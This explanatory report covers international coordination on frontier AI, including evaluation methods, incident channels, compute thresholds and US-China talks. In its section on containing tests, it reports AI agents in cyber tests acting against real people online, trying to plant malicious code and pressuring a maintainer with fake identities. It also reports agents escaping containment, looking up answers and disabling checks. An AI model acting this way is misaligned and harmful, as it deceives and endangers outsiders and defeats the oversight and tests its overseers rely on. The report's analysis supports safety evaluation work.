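# International coordination on frontier AI: evaluation standards, incident reporting, and cyber and biosecurity red lines

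## What is being proposed, and why these areas?

International coordination on frontier AI means arrangements between governments to handle the most serious risks of the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. These models can cause harm outside the country where they were built, because someone elsewhere can use one to break into a bank or get help with a pathogen. Governments, researchers and campaigners have therefore proposed that states, including rivals, agree on a few narrow matters: how to test the models, which incidents to report to other governments, and what to rule out in cyber operations and biology.

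Countries have already done a small amount of shared testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Its result depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. Several countries have set up AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, though some use other names, such as safety institute. In 2024 a group of them formed an international network (the Network), which was later renamed to refer to measurement, evaluation and science. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Network's pilot exercise, in which members tested models with software from Britain and Singapore. Some proposals would add common capability thresholds,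 which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which extra duties or limits begin.

Reporting covers AI incidents, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm. Escalation means passing an incident from national handling to other governments or an international body. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh give the example of thieves who steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and spread them around the world. Anyone with a copy could run and alter the model. American officials would then need to quickly reach Chinese officials who understand the technology. In September 2026 the two governments proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead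 of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that the parties agree must not occur. In biology, the usual candidate is a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards such as refusal training, filters and account checks. In cyber, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants Washington and Beijing to define limits on AI-enabled operations as part of a crisis-management mechanism. A public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks governments for prohibitions of this general kind. Any such ban raises the problem of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

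### From swapping notes to binding rules

People who favour "cooperation on AI safety" often mean very different things by it. Bucknall and colleagues use the word for two activities. Coordination is acknowledging shared views, or pursuing common goals separately and in parallel. Their example is the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024. Collaboration is doing something together, as when the American and British institutes jointly tested a model. A finer scale ranks proposals by how much freedom a government gives up:

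1. Exchanging information. Governments tell each other what they know and stay free to ignore it. Elmgren and Koh's channel belongs here, since it would be voluntary and would carry technical facts, with no enforceable commitments.
2. Common vocabulary. Governments agree what counts as, say, a serious incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions, alongside routine information sharing, notification procedures and reviews after an incident.
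3. Common method. Governments run the same test, or record the same facts about an incident, in the same way. The Network's joint exercises are an attempt at this. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends compatible evaluation methods and event records, and does not ask for identical legal systems.
4. Mutual recognition of results. One government accepts another's test and does not repeat it. Bucknall and colleagues come near this when they hope that countries could build on each other's assessments, but they do not ask any government to give up its own.
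5. Binding rule. A government owes a duty to other governments and answers to them for a breach. A red line belongs here if it is to be more than a statement of intent.

People who disagree about US-China talks mostly disagree about where on this scale to aim. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next round of talks can deliver neither this nor Triolo's red lines. They want technical officials to meet regularly and exchange their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining or aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms".

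Their model is the most prominent US-China understanding about AI, the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander read it as two national policies that the leaders announced together. In their reading, each side had its own reasons for the policy, neither made its restraint depend on the other's, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

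The scale leaves out how much a government reveals, which is important because even a weak commitment can involve risky exchanges of information. If engineers from different countries met informally for an afternoon to compare ways of getting a model to plan a cyberattack, they could reveal a great deal without binding anyone to anything. A binding duty to call another government within three days of a theft need not reveal anything about how models work.

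### How analysts pick topics for rivals

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents and recommends topics on which the two countries' concerns or remedies overlap. Bucknall and colleagues instead ask what each side might lose by working together.

Rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before, sometimes because neither could manage a danger alone. In other cases they wanted to share costs, as on the International Space Station, or to make each other's behaviour more predictable, as with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Sometimes the leader gave technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent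 unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

AI safety research does not always separate so cleanly from the thing it is meant to make safe. Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks:

- Joint work could push the whole frontier forward. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, made models safer and also more useful.
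- It could help the rival in particular to catch up, through the results themselves or through access to people and equipment.
- It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. A serious estimate of what an AI-driven cyberattack would do to a country's power grid requires knowing where the grid is weak.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, for example to plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

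They then rate four areas of technical work against these risks. Verification covers methods for confirming claims about a model or data centre. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the shared software and computing power used for safety research, and evaluations are tests of models.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
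|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because writing them mostly means codifying what everybody already knows. Bucknall and colleagues include standards for AI incidents here, which would set a common definition, the facts to share, who receives them, and the size of event that triggers a report. The risk they see is political, since states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries, although the researchers consider such abuse the exception. Verification is nearly as suitable because the parties can restrict the checks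 to properties they have agreed in advance. An inspector in a data centre might still see more than intended, and a partner who helps design the check might build in a way to cheat it.

Infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster meant for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Much of the risk from evaluations comes from elicitation. A good test of a dangerous ability includes techniques for getting the most out of the model, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since written the instruction into the system prompts of some reasoning models. A precise score for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it. Tests in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters and cyber operations also contain specialist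 knowledge that governments guard, in both their questions and their answers.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and protocols is "less-challenging" for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations. The gap is not large. No rating in their table is above moderate, and they say countries need not avoid the two harder areas. They did not compare benefits, so a riskier area could still be the better place to start. The ratings are also their own judgement. None of them lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might well rate the same areas differently.

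Even so, the ranking fits poorly with a common view among advocates of US-China talks that shared evaluation is the easy first step. Singer (2026), one of Bucknall's co-authors, takes that view in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He wants the two countries to start with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists among its priorities harder tests of cyber ability and studies of how much a model helps a would-be biological attacker. Its more than 100 contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It cites Bucknall's paper for the idea that safety research is often an area of mutual interest, with an exception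 for sensitive intellectual property.

The two positions are closer than they look, because "evaluation" covers several activities. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could, at fairly low risk, share the software that runs tests, research on whether tests are reliable, and tests for false or biased content. Singer would bar each side from explaining how it prompts models into disclosing sensitive data, and from sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. There is also less to leak when both sides already know how to run a test. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

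The cyber and biosecurity proposals still face a problem, because the safest tests to share are the ones furthest from weapons. If each side also keeps its elicitation methods secret, it can share a score but not the information the other side needs to judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Talks about testing may be a sensible first step, but a common test for the most dangerous abilities would come much later.

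### Are governments already converging?

The most ambitious recent use of the overlap method is *The Essential Convergence* (2026) by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The report, which the group's president Sundeep Waslekar and his team launched in Geneva on 6 July, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks covering four risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the launch, describes the central finding in its note *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) as a shift from what governments should do to what they "are already doing".

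Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) sets out the compact's five parts, of which only the last two would be binding. An incident exchange would collect near misses, safety failures and red-team findings. A risk protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks. An insurance facility would create a financial incentive, since insurers would demand safety standards before covering a high-risk system. An international accord would define unacceptable uses, including systems that enable weapons of mass destruction and systems that can permanently escape human control. A "two-key" rule would let developers release the most dangerous scientific models only with independent approval. Offensive cyber operations come first in the list of risks but are not among the two named examples of unacceptable uses.

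Waslekar also thinks countries can agree on which models need this attention. According to ICT4Peace's record of the launch meeting, he said they could use a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations used to train a model.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, one of the launch's co-hosts, makes the fullest country-by-country case for convergence. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations, and an American draft bill proposes a comparable one. The European Union, China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States all have some arrangement for testing models before release. California and New York have laws on reporting serious incidents.

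The similarity is real, but the instruments are very different in kind. The United Arab Emirates entry is the framework of one company, G42, and one of the Chinese entries is a laboratory's own framework. The American bill is a discussion draft. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for agencies to design a voluntary scheme, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it rejects mandatory licensing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the evaluation process under that order as "voluntary, contested, and incomplete", and adds that no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation. Brazil's status is uncertain, because the article counts it among countries that have passed laws, while the Strategic Foresight Group's own summary lists it as still developing legislation.

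Similar wording mostly does not show that these governments would accept a binding rule. The laws in this collection bind companies, and the legislature that passed them can repeal them without asking anyone abroad. If a government would keep its rule even after its rival dropped the equivalent one, the rule serves its own interest and a treaty adds fairly little. Otherwise the rule depends on what the rival does, and a document written for domestic purposes contains no evidence about what the government would promise or accept in return. Similar wording does support a common vocabulary and perhaps common methods. It also makes a later treaty easier, because a country that already requires testing at home would have less to change.

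Events since the launch fit that narrower reading. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi met in Washington in September but did not reach a formal AI agreement. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) interpreted the summer's conferences as a sign that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Waslekar's team expects national systems to stay different and asks only for shared minimum safeguards.

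The team also proposes an approach that depends less on the two AI powers, which it calls demand-side governance. Countries that buy AI would set safety conditions through procurement, certification and insurance rules, and a developer that wanted to sell there would have to comply. Large markets have this leverage over companies that sell access to their models, but much less over models whose weights anyone can download, and none over what a developer's own government does with the developer's models.

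### Does cooperation help the rival?

The main objection to these proposals is strategic. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, two governments can each restrain their developers or let them proceed freely. Letting them proceed wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if it doesn't, so both governments do it, and both face more danger than if both had held back. Disclosure poses a similar problem. Reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the disadvantages fall on whoever reports it, and the report may show attackers where to look.

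The objection contains two fears. One is leakage, where joint work teaches the rival something. The other is uneven compliance, where both sides promise restraint but only the more honest one keeps its promise. Wagman (2026) addresses the second in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

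Officials on both sides hold some version of these fears. Trump has argued that tighter regulation could let China overtake the United States, and his government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported. Chinese officials accuse Washington of seeking a monopoly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would need China's cooperation and for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. The state-run *Global Times* called his proposal a Cold War playbook. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on its openly downloadable models as using safety talks to hold back China's industry.

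The usual reply is to keep cooperation narrow and defensive. Zhang and Du argue that the United States has an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains, even if it does not trust China, share models with it or slow down. China has the same interest. Elmgren and Koh design their channel on this principle, with no enforceable commitments and no one-sided advantage. They consider the worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms, but argue that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. They see signs of this belief in Xi's repeated calls for emergency planning and in Washington's alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. Former American officials go further, arguing that safety talks would give Washington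 insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That is a good argument in Washington, but Beijing can make the same one about gaining insight into American systems, which is the exposure that worries the sceptics.

Narrowing the topic addresses the fear of leakage better than the fear of uneven compliance. It can reduce leakage a good deal, because the parties choose what to discuss and can leave out prompts, biological detail and the weak points of their own networks. It removes uneven compliance only where nobody has promised to hold back. A notification channel, for example, slows neither side's development, so a partner that breaks the agreement gains little beyond keeping its own failures quiet. But if one side gives up an offensive capability under a prohibition and the other secretly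 keeps it, the loss could be serious however narrow the wording. Wagman therefore wants both shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

It is also unclear what counts as defensive, because attackers can use the same model that helps defenders find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. It held back public release and set up Project Glasswing to help organisations repair their systems first. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None of the participants at its launch was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Chinese banks and hospitals also have flaws to repair, but Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave the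 issue off the agenda.

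## What would a common evaluation standard have to fix?

Two competent testers can examine the same model for the same danger and reach opposite conclusions, because a test involves about ten choices and most have more than one reasonable answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous, "though with greatly varying levels of rigor". A common standard would have to settle enough of the choices in a test for one country to understand another's result.

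*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is an early step by governments toward a common standard. It is the first guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members finished it in July. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

### The choices inside a test

Suppose two testers want to know whether a new AI model would make cyberattacks easier. Each begins with a threat model, an account of who would misuse the AI and how. One pictures a teenager with a paid subscription, and the other a state hacking team that has stolen the weights. Most later choices depend on the threat model, yet the Network's members have not agreed that every test needs one. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published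 in February 2026, lists this as an open question, partly because some tests only measure performance on public question sets. The European Union goes further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must write scenarios for each serious risk they identify and pay particular attention to offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

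The testers then pick tasks. One downloads a public set of security puzzles, and the other builds a simulated company network. Anyone can repeat the public test, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. The leading models may also all score near the maximum, which makes it hard to rank them. Private tasks reduce the risk of leaked answers, but outsiders can't check their quality. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that NIST, the American standards agency, has launched a programme that keeps its test data hidden from models before testing, starting with models that handle both images and text.

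Elicitation probably leaves the most room for disagreement. One tester might enter each question as written, while another spends a week rewording the instructions and lets the model reason for longer. The Network advises testers to treat elicitation as an experiment and divide the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, roughly 70 to 80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final group beforehand, because testers who tune their prompts on the questions they later report can overstate the model's ability. The guidance lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes.

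A common standard would even have to define "the same model." A company that hosts a model may compress its weights to save memory or limit how much text the model can take in at once, and either can change what the model can do. The Network wants testers to record which company hosted the model and to investigate if their results differ a lot from the developer's.

A prompt that suits one model can confuse another, so the Network wants identical scoring for all models but lets the prompts vary when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. This could help rivals, who could agree on the number of attempts and the amount of computing and expert time allowed for elicitation while keeping their prompts secret. However, neither could then check how hard the other had tried.

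Testers must also decide whether to switch the safeguards off. Testing with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the filters. Both are worth measuring, and the scores can differ widely. The Network only asks testers to record which they chose and why.

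Testers then need a human baseline to interpret a score. A model's 10% completion rate is worrying if professionals manage 5%, but much less so if students manage 60%. One tester might recruit students for an afternoon, and the other might hire security professionals for a week. For misuse, it is often more useful to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine. The Network's guidance does not cover these comparisons, which researchers call human uplift studies.

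Testers can also disagree about grading. An AI grader is cheap and consistent, but testers have to check a sample of its marks against human ones. They also need to agree on what counts as solving a task. Models sometimes look up the answer online or disable the check that would have exposed a failure. The Network treats this as cheating, which makes sense if the test is meant to measure a particular skill. A tester who wants to know what a model could do in a real attack might count it as a success, since attackers can use the same shortcuts.

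### How the number of attempts changes the answer

If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, it fails all of *n* attempts with probability 0.95ⁿ. Its chance of succeeding at least once, which testers call pass@*n*, is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts in each run | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

Suppose two governments agree that a model is dangerous if it succeeds in at least 50% of runs. A tester who allows ten attempts per run reports 40% and clears the model. A tester who allows fifty reports 92% and flags it. The same model crosses the threshold at fourteen attempts. A threshold that does not specify the number of attempts therefore allows the same model to pass or fail. Company practice does not provide a default either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability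 Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, records results within five attempts for some tests of weapons-related knowledge and flexible limits on computing for cyber tests.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. Someone attacking a computer often learns at once whether an attempt worked and can easily try again, so fifty attempts may be realistic, unless each failure alerts the defenders. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory might need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong, so success on the first attempt is much more informative there. A common standard would probably need different numbers for cyber and biology.

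The result also depends on how testers combine the attempts. For the model above, the average success rate is 5% however many attempts it makes. If testers accept only an answer that most of ten attempts agree on, the model will almost never pass. The Network mentions all three methods and asks testers to pick one that fits what they want to measure.

An average success rate doesn't show how many more tasks a model would solve with repeated attempts. A model that averages 5% across 100 tasks might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case fifty attempts at each would solve about 92 of them. Another model with the same average might always solve five tasks and never solve the other 95, so fifty attempts would still solve only five. An attacker would much prefer the first model, but testers would have to share their results task by task to reveal the difference.

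Test results also depend on luck. If a tester makes only 20 attempts at a task that the model solves 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance of seeing no successes. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 20 is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 14%, and a model with that rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time. The Network asks testers to report this kind of uncertainty, and NIST has tested a more precise way to estimate it on 22 models and three sets of questions. A standard would still have to specify how to act on the estimate, because a cautious government might act whenever it can't rule out that a model is over the line, while a more relaxed one might act only when it is confident that the model is.

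A tester who wants a particular verdict could choose the number of attempts after seeing the results. The obvious remedy is preregistration, which means writing down the method before the test starts. The Network calls this best practice, but its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results and sets no threshold for danger.

### Containing and reporting the test

Testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's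 Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, since a human attacker would have it, so they reached the internet without breaking out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. It now plans tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that the intended solution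 to each task works.

Other testers had made related mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes between the cases. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

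An international standard should cover containment because a badly contained test may harm people in another country, which gives other governments a direct interest in how testers run it. Containment also affects scores, since a model that can download tools from the internet will probably solve more tasks than one in a sealed environment. Two countries could get different results for that reason alone. Testers therefore have to trade realism against safety, and a standard could at least require them to report how they did so.

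The Network's guidance, finished in the same month as the incident, barely covers this. It recommends turning off internet access when a test doesn't need it, but the stated purpose is to stop models from looking up answers. It leaves agent tests, and the design of the isolated environments they run in, to other documents. Agents are the Network's next priority, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

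The last choice is what to report. One tester publishes a single percentage, while the other also publishes the model version, the settings, the approaches that failed, and full logs, including any signs that the model suspected a test. The Network prefers the fuller record because it lets others repeat the work. In cyber and biology, though, a full record could help an attacker or reveal the answers to the next test. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute proposes that testers explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of how they got past the safeguards. That seems workable for the public, but a rival government might need some of those details before it believed the result.

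### Four things that people call a standard

Good practice is a list of what careful testers do, such as recording the number of attempts. It doesn't set that number, so a tester can follow it with one attempt or fifty. Governments can agree on such a list fairly easily because none of them has to change a result or give up a test it prefers.

Fixing the method is harder because everyone has to use the same tasks, or at least the same budget and scoring, so some governments must abandon tests they consider better. The method also goes out of date as models improve and the tasks leak. Some specialists doubt that one method could suit every purpose. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework to help organisations build their own tests and avoid a "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

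A shared threshold needs both a fixed method and a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. Two governments might agree that a model succeeds 40% of the time within ten attempts and still disagree about whether anyone should release it. They have more reason to disagree if the company that made it is based in one of their countries. The science is also unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk among the things researchers still need to work out.

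Accepting another country's result is even harder, because a government has to trust people as well as a method. It has to believe that the foreign laboratory tested the version the company actually sells, and that nobody pressured the laboratory to be lenient. By accepting the result, it also accepts any mistakes the laboratory made. For ordinary products, countries can rely on laboratories that meet ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competent testing, but frontier AI testing has no established equivalent.

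### What existed in 2026

Most documents cited as AI testing standards give guidance on good practice, and the exceptions are national documents. In the table below, TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

| Document | Audience | Legal force | Threshold for a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Outside testers | None | None |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Research funders and policymakers | None | None |
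| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act | Each company defines its own |
| TC260's generative AI requirements | Companies serving the Chinese public | Technical standard that supports binding rules | Pass rates for content, none for dangerous abilities |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Voluntary, with certification available | None |
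| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities | Voluntary for developers | Set by an intelligence agency, classified |

TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) comes closest to setting a fixed test method with a numerical pass mark. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and its model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. But the questions mainly cover topics such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy, so the test would reveal very little about whether a model can break into a network. TC260's broader *AI Safety Governance Framework* addresses weapons and loss of control, but mostly as principles.

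ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. An organisation can be certified by showing that it has policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI systems, even if no one has measured what a particular model can do.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more demanding. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art". For elicitation, they must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and try to avoid underestimating what the model can do. This wording will stay current longer than a fixed number of attempts would, but two companies can disagree in good faith about what the state of the art is. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include requesting access to models and ordering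 recalls.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside testers, unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this comparison rests partly on similar benchmark scores. The "similarly safe" exemption is a limited form of accepting someone else's result, and it works within a single legal system, where one regulator can settle disputes. Countries that wanted to rely on each other's tests would have no such regulator.

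The American arrangement is the least useful to other countries. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, has agencies build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether their model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The public may get the model later. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order does not cover biological tests.

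The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but did not disclose what it measures or when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). After a nonprofit sued for the key documents, the administration declined to produce them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

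Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published cyber test would show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous. But it also covers matters that would be much less risky to disclose. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. An ally could more easily trust a result that such a centre had checked, even without seeing the tasks.

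American policy on transparency is also inconsistent. The United States belongs to the Network, whose members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. Their guidance builds on a NIST draft. Yet in June 2026 Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two senior officials about reports that the government had told NIST's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026).

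### Which models get tested?

No government can test every model, so each needs a way to choose which ones to test. Most laws and proposals set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per weight in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law uses that figure as its threshold, as do several of the instruments that advocates of convergence cite. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

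With a compute trigger, the developer can calculate before training starts whether the rules will apply, and nobody has to run a dangerous test to find out. Governments can also agree on a compute threshold even if they disagree about what is dangerous.

A compute threshold goes out of date, however. If better methods halve the training compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, well below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. Meanwhile, ordinary models grow, so the threshold catches many that are no longer near the frontier. The experts who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter had assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold, which may have suited the handful of large models that existed when the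 Act passed, might soon become unsuitable.

Computing after training can improve a model's performance without adding to its training total. The model in the earlier example went from 5% to 92% because the tester allowed fifty attempts, and longer reasoning can also improve performance. California's law counts operations that the developer spends on later fine-tuning, which helps with models that developers keep improving, but it doesn't count extra computing that a user buys.

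The American order avoids this by using the ability itself as the trigger. In principle that is better, because governments worry about ability. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies for testing. A developer also can't check its own model against a classified threshold, and a foreign government can't adopt a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

The sensible compromise is to use training compute to decide which models to examine, and test results to decide which ones are subject to extra requirements. An international agreement would need a fixed date for revising the compute threshold and a way to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

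## Do tests run in different countries give comparable results?

Government institutes have published three joint testing exercises since 2024, and the results shifted with the language of the test, the settings and the person marking the answers. They are weaker evidence on whether two governments testing separately would reach the same verdict, because one institute often ran the models for everyone.

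All three exercises came from the Network. Political leaders agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. AISI listed ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed the name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. AISI says the change reflects a new focus on the science of evaluation, meant to build trust and help people adopt AI. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year. Britain now coordinates the Network, while NIST says the American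 centre will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### What happened when institutes tested together

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | The United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan |
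| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 security puzzles | Britain, the European Union and Australia |

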